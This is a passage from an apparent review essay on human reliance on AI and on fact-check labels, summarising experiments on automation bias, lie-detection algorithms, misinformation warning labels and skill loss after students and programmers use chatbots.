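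Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing by leaving a blank. With access to the AI, these participants got 14% to 17% of the questions right, compared with 7% to 11% for those without the payments. Where they had to request advice, they requested it less often, for instance on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still left only 2% to 8% of the questions blank. In the first of these experiments, people with the AI got 17% right and about 81% wrong, so they lost about 38 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about 8 cents, so both groups would have done better by leaving every question blank.

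### Wrong answers to problems that people could solve

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles for which a wrong answer comes to mind first. Most people could solve them with some care, whereas nobody can work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking harder. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

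Participants could consult a chatbot inside the survey. A hidden prompt made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, about 14 points fewer.

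Those averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. Following the wrong answers is a clear case of automation bias, because the puzzle contained everything people needed to find the mistake. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the bad advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

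In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents per correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, and told them straight away whether each answer was right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments come closest to testing how people do without AI after using it. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which was placed at random. Without time pressure or payment, people solved 46.9% of the unaided puzzles in one experiment and 42.4% in the other, close to the 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. Using the AI for a few minutes doesn't seem to have made people much worse at the next puzzle. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different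 pools and some got the unaided puzzle first.

That experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked at feedback separately. People discussed five questions about science, logic or probability with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong.

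Without that feedback, people didn't learn which assistant to trust. The one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The researchers had chosen hard questions, on which students in a trial run averaged 47%, so participants had little chance of spotting the errors. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot to check the news often do so because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether the verdict was right.

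### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right and on how much people gain or lose by having it. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the advice is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and p the share of the advice that is right. The average change in accuracy is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is above zero when p is greater than l/(g + l).

With Shaw and Nave's rounded figures, the chatbot had to be right 37.5% of the time, or 15/(25 + 15), to break even. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have raised the average score, because people solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone and so had more to gain from right answers than to lose from wrong ones.

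Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report a much less favourable balance for raters judging a mix of factual, reasoning and AI-safety questions. Groups of three, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 61.7% of the time when a model suggested possible answers. With the suggestions, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on questions the model got right and 16.1 points lower on questions it got wrong (20.6%, against 36.7% unaided). At those rates, the suggestions would break even if the model were right about 69% of the time (16.1/(7.3 + 16.1)). The model alone was right 65.3% of the time, slightly below that threshold, which is consistent with the small fall in overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution against reading these differences between conditions as causal effects.

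The break-even point also rises with the user's own ability. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback, people without those incentives solved 42.4% of puzzles without the chatbot, and their figures give a break-even point of about 31%. People with the incentives solved 64.2%, and their break-even point is about 53%. These estimates are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, but the direction makes sense, since people who are already good at a task have less to gain from correct advice and more to lose from wrong advice. Someone who follows the news closely therefore needs a more accurate chatbot than a casual reader does.

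For headlines, He and colleagues' first experiment gives break-even points of about 51% for true stories and 37% for false ones. These are measured in trust and leave out "unverifiable" verdicts. Their chatbots were well above both, but a chatbot that does well on average can still do badly on some questions. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested did far worse when the question contained a subtle falsehood, so the same chatbot could be well above break-even for ordinary questions and below it for someone who partly believes a rumour.

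As AI gets more accurate, people's average accuracy should rise too, even as they get worse at catching the mistakes that remain. One reason they get worse is that checking a more accurate assistant has less benefit. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and its user catches 40% of its mistakes and never rejects a right answer. The user ends up right 85% of the time. If the user switches to an assistant that is right 95% of the time and stops checking, the user will be right 95% of the time but catch none of its mistakes. Pilots and doctors who work with reliable automation are also tempted to stop checking it.

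The experiments support parts of this account. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start and cut back only after seeing it fail. People have fewer chances to see a more accurate AI fail. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people followed a model with 89% accuracy more closely than one with 54%.

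The remaining mistakes are also likely to be hard for people to spot. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters answered 36.7% of questions correctly when the model was wrong, compared with about 76% (inferred from the overall figures) when it was right. People and models often get the same questions wrong. As models improve, they will probably stop making obvious errors first, leaving errors that look plausible to most readers.

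Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Meeting that standard means reducing l in the formula to zero. Greater accuracy alone doesn't do this; people have to use the advice differently, for example by reasoning first.

### When the question is whether someone is lying

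People are more wary of AI verdicts when following one means calling another person a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on written lies. In it, 768 people each wrote a true and a false description of their weekend plans, and could earn £2 if a reader believed the false one. The researchers trained an algorithm on these statements, and it classified 66.9% of them correctly. It flagged 81% of the lies as false, but also 47% of the true statements.

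Then 2,040 judges each read one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies, that they would earn 50p for a correct judgement, and that accusing a writer of lying could cost the writer a bonus. Judges without the algorithm accused only 19% of writers and were right 46.5% of the time, no better than chance. Judges who were automatically shown its verdict accused 30% and were right 56.5% of the time.

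According to the published rates, judges who saw the verdict caught about 37% of lies, up from 16%, while the share of honest writers they accused barely changed, from 23% to 24%. The verdicts made judges better at telling lies from truth (sensitivity, d′, rose from about −0.3 to 0.4) and more willing to accuse (response bias, c, fell from about 0.9 to 0.5). But judges made an accusation in only 40% of the cases the algorithm labelled a lie. If they had copied its verdict every time, they would have been right about 67% of the time.

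Judges who had asked for the verdict behaved differently. Von Schenk and colleagues let another group buy it for 5p, and nearly a third did. When the algorithm labelled a statement a lie, these buyers accused the writer 85% of the time. They don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In a further group, judges who asked for the verdict but didn't get it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who didn't ask, and the difference was not significant. A person who tags the chatbot Grok under a post has also asked for a verdict, and may be readier to act on it than someone who comes across one.

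The researchers didn't tell the judges that the algorithm was 67% accurate, as *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a later paper on AI lie detection, points out. This makes it hard to say how much the judges should have relied on it.

Loconte and colleagues did give people that kind of information. Their 373 participants each judged ten statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, with help from a made-up model that reported its confidence in each prediction. The more confident the model was, the further people moved away from its prediction, especially when it predicted a lie. Their input either made the model's performance worse or left it no better. Part of this may come from the scale, which ran from −50 for a certain lie to 50 for a certain truth. Someone who prefers moderate ratings will be further from an extreme prediction than from a mild one. That preference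 wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations in particular. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume honesty and dislike the social consequences of calling someone a liar, and they also found that participants overrated their ability to spot lies.

People accept an AI's verdict on a false headline more easily, perhaps because they are not facing the headline's author. They also accept its verdict fairly readily on whether a machine wrote something. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written and how much had come from GPT-2, an early language model. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, other participants or linguists, and could revise their own. They moved further towards ChatGPT's estimate than towards other participants', and their accuracy improved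 mainly when they relied on good advice.

The researchers call these articles "deepfake news", but the task was to spot machine-written text, which may be true. People's low accuracy at such tasks leaves a lot of room for outside help to improve it. Fu and Hanaki cite a review of 56 studies in which people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes was 55.5% across all kinds and only 52% for text. They also cite experiments by Groh and colleagues on deepfake videos, in which people who saw an AI model's prediction did better than both people without it and the model alone.

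## Warning labels on social media posts

Social media platforms put verdicts beside posts years before people could ask a chatbot for one. Facebook began tagging stories as "Disputed" in December 2016, and researchers have since run dozens of experiments on such labels. Most measure only how people respond to labelled posts, but a few also measure responses to unlabelled ones, which is closer to the question of whether ready-made verdicts change how people judge news for themselves.

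### The main kinds of label

A fact-checker warning marks a claim that professional fact-checkers have disputed or rated false, and often links to their reasons. Community Notes on X are similar, but volunteers write them. X displays a note only if it flags the post as potentially misleading and other contributors have rated the note helpful. An "AI-generated" tag, which TikTok was using by September 2023, identifies content made with AI but doesn't indicate whether it is true.

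Source ratings apply to the outlet rather than the individual story. They give readers some of the information professional fact-checkers look for when they leave a page to find out who is behind it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) tested source ratings on full articles and found them more helpful than fact-checks, probably in part because a source label takes much less time to read. However, they did not improve article ratings among US readers, and good outlets also get things wrong. The paper cites the *New York Times*, which falsely reported that Saddam Hussein had or was acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

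### What a label does to the post that carries it

Warning labels make people less likely to believe false posts. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw true and false posts, either with no labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. If a third of people would believe a false headline without a warning, a proportional fall of 27.6% means about a quarter would believe it with one.

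Warning labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among the participants who most distrusted fact-checkers. An earlier review, Martel and Rand's *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), also concluded that labels generally work across party lines.

The wording of a label affects how many people believe a false headline. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed Americans nine political headlines in May 2017. Without tags or warnings, 29% accepted the false headlines as accurate. A "Disputed" tag cut this to 19%, and "Rated false" cut it to 16%. "Disputed" may suggest the matter is still open. Neither tag measurably reduced willingness to share.

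Not every experiment finds a benefit. *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, by Lees, McCarter and Sarno, tested imitations of Twitter's tags from the 2020 US elections and found no fall in belief. Sharing fell among Democrats and Independents but not among Republicans. The study had only 318 participants, so it is much weaker evidence than the pooled result. Twitter's vague wording may also explain why belief did not fall.

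Evidence from real platforms is scarcer and less encouraging than evidence from experiments. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, cites research by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman on real Twitter warnings, which found that labels did not change overall how much people interacted with posts, although warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. People in experiments answer a question about accuracy immediately after seeing a label, whereas people on a platform may repost a story to amuse their friends or annoy their opponents, or reply to a labelled post to make fun of it. Interaction is therefore a poor measure of belief, but the experiments probably overstate how much labels affect the spread of false posts.

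In three experiments with 1,313 participants, Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that people also relied on misplaced warnings when deciding which news to trust. They argue that this habit is reasonable when humans write most warnings and get most of them right. It becomes riskier as AI systems take over the labelling, if readers keep trusting labels as before without knowing how often the new ones are wrong.

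Evidence is mixed on whether readers discount a warning when they know it came from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI did. *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) concludes from earlier work that labels credited to fact-checkers, algorithms or other users can reduce belief by similar amounts.

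### Posts without a label

Warnings on some posts can also change how people judge the rest. Fact-checkers can't check every post, so one without a warning may have passed a check or never had one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued that readers who consider both possibilities will believe unlabelled posts more, including false ones.

The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability that a reader gives a headline before looking for a label, and q the share of headlines that the reader thinks fact-checkers have checked. Suppose for simplicity that the checkers make no mistakes and label only what is false. Then every true headline goes unlabelled, and so does a share 1 − q of the false ones. The reader's belief in an unlabelled headline should be

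π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

which is higher than π whenever q is above zero. A reader who starts at 50% and thinks that three-quarters of headlines have been checked should move to 80%. If the reader thinks the share is one in twenty, belief should rise only to about 51%. And if checkers also mark true headlines as true, an unlabelled headline is simply one that nobody has checked, and belief should stay at π.

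Pennycook and colleagues tested warning labels in 2017 with 5,271 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Everyone rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. The group without tags rated 22.0% of false headlines as accurate. The group with tags rated 18.7% of the tagged false headlines and 22.9% of the untagged ones as accurate. It also rated more true headlines as accurate, 54.2% compared with 53.0% in the group without tags.

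These changes are small, but the tag was easy to miss, and the rise for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the fall for tagged ones. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

In the second experiment, in 2019, researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture for 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

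| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The proportion of people who thought unstamped headlines had been verified also fell from 38.3% to 16.0%, which is good evidence that this belief had made people more willing to share them.

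Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could do more harm than good if fact-checkers check too few false stories. Let t be the share of false headlines with a warning, w the fall in belief or sharing for those headlines, and i the rise for false headlines without one. Labels increase average belief in or sharing of false headlines when t is less than i/(w + i). This threshold is about 26% using the first experiment's estimates and about 32% using the second's figures for false headlines.

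Real coverage is probably far below that. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the posts users had asked Grok about displayed a Community Note. Labels can also come late. In 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, according to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite. In that time, a false story could spread without a label while others around it had one.

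But the threshold assumes that i stays the same however few posts get labels, while the formula implies that i should shrink as labels become rarer. Participants in the second experiment had read that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines, so it was reasonable for them to infer a lot from a missing stamp. On X, even if half the posts in Wack and Warren's sample were false and every displayed note was on a false one, only about 7% of the false posts would have a note. A reader who knew that would raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was true from 50% to about 52%.

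In this simple model, even very few warning labels reduce average belief in false headlines if readers accurately estimate how much fact-checkers check. Labels raise average belief in false headlines only if readers overestimate how much is checked. Readers may well do so, but the experiments can't show by how much, because the researchers set the share of headlines checked.

There is little independent evidence for the implied truth effect. Clayton and colleagues also looked for it and reported in their abstract that tags "did not affect" belief in unlabelled headlines. But their estimates are close to those of Pennycook and colleagues. On a four-point scale, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when others were tagged "Rated false", compared with about 0.03 in the first Pennycook experiment. The Clayton study was too small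 to distinguish a rise of that size from zero. It also took place a couple of months before the Pennycook experiment, so it was not an attempt to replicate it.

Labels on AI-generated images may have a similar effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports that people were more likely to fall for misleading posts when the picture was made by a human and had no AI label. Readers who learn to look for the label may take its absence as a sign that a post is trustworthy, but real photographs with false captions are a common kind of misinformation.

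### Doubt that spreads to true news

Warnings can also make people doubt true headlines. Some of Clayton and colleagues' participants first saw a general message about misleading articles, modelled on the tips that Facebook had put at the top of its News Feed. Among people who saw no tags, the message lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true headlines by 0.12. It did not lower belief in true headlines among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, perhaps because the tags gave them something specific to doubt.

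"AI-generated" tags have a similar effect. In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed about 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. Some were the originals and others were versions ChatGPT wrote from the same articles. The tag lowered accuracy ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it. A "false" tag lowered them by 9.33 points. Without tags, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so they were objecting to the label rather than the writing.

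In the second experiment, some readers were told what the tag meant. Readers rated the headlines lower if they were told that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no explanation. They did not rate them lower if they were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. People seem to assume that AI did all the work unless told otherwise.

Labels may matter less when readers can judge an argument on its merits than when they see only a headline, which gives them little to go on besides its source. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

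Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) help distinguish better judgement from greater general doubt. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the averages for people who saw no tags give a d′ of about 0.85 and a c of about −0.35, where a negative c means a lean towards calling headlines fake. For the untagged headlines that people saw alongside tagged ones, d′ is again about 0.85 and c is about −0.32, slightly closer to neutral. These people told true from false about as well as those who saw no tags, but were slightly more trusting. The implied truth effect in that experiment was therefore a change in attitude, with no sign of a loss of skill.

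The general warning and the "AI-generated" tag also seem to have changed readers' attitudes, this time towards doubt, since belief in true and false headlines fell by similar amounts. More doubt may not be what readers need, since Pfänder and Altay found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) that people already misjudge true news more often than false news.

A warning placed only on false headlines will usually raise d′ while people can see it, because the label itself separates some false items from the rest, even if readers have not become better judges. Even the immediate effect is unsettled. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a project to reanalyse the raw data from earlier experiments on labels, media-literacy tips and similar measures, using d′ and c throughout. As of June 2025, they considered it unclear whether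 such measures help people discriminate better or just make them more sceptical.

### After the labels disappear

Researchers have sometimes retested people without the labels, but usually on the same headlines. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed people 36 headlines with "true" or "false" tags and had them rate the same headlines a week later without tags. People did best on the later test if the tag had appeared just after they read each headline, rather than before or while they read it, according to the review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022). Perhaps people remember a verdict better when it corrects an impression they have already formed.

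The benefit tends to fade. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that belief in corrected false headlines partly returned in later tests. *Is Explanation the Cure?* reports that few studies have looked at the long-term effect of warning labels, and that those few generally find it fades.

These tests measure memory for particular stories. To measure transfer, researchers would have to show people labels repeatedly, remove the labels, and then test the same people on new headlines. Few such studies exist, if any, even though major platforms have used labels for a decade. The untagged headlines in the first Pennycook experiment are the nearest substitute here. They were new to the participants, and d′ held steady. But the participants could still see labels on other headlines, and they judged only 24 headlines in one sitting, far too few to replace their usual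 practice at judging news.

### Applying this to chatbots

Labels reach people who had no doubts about a post, while a conversational checker usually helps only those who ask, so the benefits of labels are hard to reproduce with chatbots. In Martel and Rand's experiments, people who distrusted fact-checkers saw the warnings without choosing to, and believed false headlines less as a result. People who distrust a chatbot can avoid consulting it. Grok's public replies could in principle work as labels for other readers, but Bobek and colleagues found that they typically reach small audiences.

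The implied truth effect should be weaker with chatbots. It depends on readers not knowing whether anyone has checked a post, and people generally know which posts they haven't asked about. Chatbots also confirm true claims, much like the "TRUE" stamps that removed the effect. Community Notes can't show readers such confirmations. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes in which volunteers had vouched for posts that users were asking Grok about, and X's rules kept all of them from appearing under the posts. The public seems to expect Grok to confirm many claims. In a survey of 1,000 US adults that Wack and Warren commissioned, the median respondent guessed that Grok rates about half of the claims it is asked about as true.

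A version of the effect could still occur within a single answer. If someone pastes in a long post and the chatbot corrects one figure, that person may assume it checked everything else and found it accurate. Chatbots often answer this way, so this seems worth testing.

The evidence on wrong labels applies more directly to AI fact-checking, because people also follow a chatbot's wrong verdicts. Asking for a verdict may even make people more willing to act on it, as it seemed to in von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detection experiment.

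Even good evidence on warning labels is a poor guide to how chatbots affect people's lasting ability to detect deception. Labels point out suspect posts, so readers who get used to them could stop looking for warning signs. Chatbot users still notice suspect claims themselves but hand over the search for evidence, which many readers of labelled posts were never going to do anyway. A chatbot can also explain its verdict at length, while readers can learn almost nothing from a tag that says "Rated false". A reader could therefore lose no skill from years of seeing labels and still get worse at finding and weighing sources after a year of asking a chatbot.

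## Mathematics, reading and programming: tests after the AI is taken away

More is known about how chatbots affect people's later unaided work in mathematics and programming than about how they affect people's later unaided judgement of news. Several studies in those two fields compared people who practised with AI to people who practised without it or with less of it, which Rani and colleagues' four-week chatbot study did not do. Most found that people who had used AI did worse once it was taken away, but the size of the drop varies a lot, and a few studies found no drop or even a gain.

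### Learning something new with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam with no help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

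In the practice sessions, the control group, who had only notes and a textbook, averaged 28 out of 100, compared with about 42 for GPT Base and 65 for GPT Tutor. In the exam, the control group averaged 32 and the GPT Base group about 27, which is 17% lower. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 10 points.

GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but it didn't produce a gain either. Its estimated effect on exam scores was −0.4 points, with an interval from about −3 to +2. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those with a textbook, but learned about as much. A better-designed tutor might do more, though the evidence so far is thin. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a practice programme that asked students for three correct answers in a row. They found only marginally significant gains on a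 delayed test, mostly on material the students had practised.

Hints may not be the only reason GPT Tutor did less harm. Its prompt also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, while GPT Base had to generate its own solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base for each answer ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, therefore checks whether students had picked up its errors. Students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. Most often, they had just asked it for the answer. Missed practice probably did more harm than GPT Base's errors, but settling the question would require testing a third assistant that gave full, correct solutions.

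The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they hadn't.

Adults learning a new tool at work can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assistant group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it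 finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find what was wrong with a piece of code, although this analysis was exploratory. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. A plausible reason for the gap is that people who had fixed more of their own mistakes were better at recognising mistakes in the quiz.

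All the programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn the library. Someone who expected to use Trio for the next year might have asked the assistant more questions and copied less.

In any online study with a no-AI control group, participants may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, control participants who also use AI on the final test may score above their own ability, while those who use it only in practice may learn less than they would have without it.

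### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse after using AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 US adults. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college entrance test, in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar during the practice problems and could type "answer?" to get a correct solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

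| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved, after AI / without AI | Test problems skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The true gap in the first experiment is probably smaller than 17 points. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. Together with a few exclusions for failing an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. More of the weakest participants therefore stayed in the AI group.

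The replication fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. Similar shares of both groups then dropped out of the analysis, and the gap shrank to 6 points. That gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). This larger, better controlled experiment is the best guide to the size of the effect on fractions, and it provides little support for the claim about persistence in the paper's title.

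In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the test questions, compared with 1% for the control group. They also got 13 percentage points fewer questions right, and both differences were significant. Among the questions they didn't skip, the AI group got about 83% right and the control group about 90%, so skipping seems to account for a little under half of the 13-point gap. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

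Participants got no reward for right answers, so it isn't surprising that some lost interest when the AI was taken away. They might have tried harder if the answers had mattered to them. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Two and a half years of homework

The Turkish students, the programmers and Liu's participants all used AI for short periods. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China, using up to 30 months of school records and a June 2025 survey of when each student had started using generative AI. About 80% had started by then.

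Six months or more after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower in the college entrance exam.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the estimates depend on a method called difference-in-differences:

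effect = (change in AI users' scores) − (change in never-users' scores over the same period)

The method gives the right answer if, without AI, the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel. This assumption fails if, for example, students turn to chatbots when they lose interest in school, because their marks would have dropped anyway.

Strömberg and colleagues make a fairly good case that this isn't the main explanation. Before the AI users started, their exam scores were almost identical to those of students who never used AI and followed the same trend. Large drops for other reasons were also very rare, with only five students losing more than 20% over six months while not using AI. Teachers writing different exams for classes full of AI users can't explain the result either, since county-wide exams showed a similar loss. Students reported their starting dates from memory, but a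 wrong date should mainly blur when the decline began. The entrance-exam results are less secure, because students take each exam only once and the researchers couldn't check whether scores had been moving in parallel beforehand.

The size of the effect is still a reason for caution. The monthly-exam loss is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or very roughly 0.7 measured against the wider spread of scores in a single subject. In the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, Bastani says a gain of 0.15 standard deviations may be worth six to nine months of extra learning, but warns that the conversion is imprecise. By that conversion, the Chinese students lost more than two years of learning within six months. This is hard to believe as a loss of general ability, but more plausible as a failure to learn the latest material,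 which is mostly what the monthly exams test.

The estimated penalty after five months of use also fell, from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting.

### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Researchers have found much less harm in some tasks. In an experiment by Karny and colleagues, people had AI help with a series of decisions in a changing situation. According to Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, they did better while they had the help, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any carry-over of learning afterwards. This result counts against the idea that any help from an AI leaves people worse off, though it doesn't prove that there was no loss.

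In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using logical rules. Between two unaided tests, participants spent 20 minutes solving these puzzles either without AI or with an assistant that revealed the position of one object per request. They earned a point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

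In the final test, the three groups were equally accurate (p = 0.91). People who had had the cheap assistant took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for those who had paid the higher price. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The improvement was 1.95 without AI and 1.32 with the cheap assistant, but that difference is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. The same is true of the evidence that cheaper help led to more requests. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss or produced an apparent one by chance. Wu and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that people who asked for help did worse later, but these people chose to ask, and the comparison between the assigned groups is much less clear.

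Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which unaided test scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, with most of the gain still there a week later. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for a test that rewarded good results, and access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. But the 2026 review also describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' essays and made no detectable difference to what they learned.

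Fischer and colleagues also made some students read on their own before they could use the tutor, and those students did worse than students who could use it throughout. The Turkish experiment would suggest the opposite, but its restriction was different. GPT Tutor limited what the AI could tell students, while Fischer and colleagues delayed access to it. Their university students were rewarded for understanding a text, so they may also have used the tutor to clear up confusion, while the Turkish students had a list of problems to get through.

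### Asking for answers and asking for help

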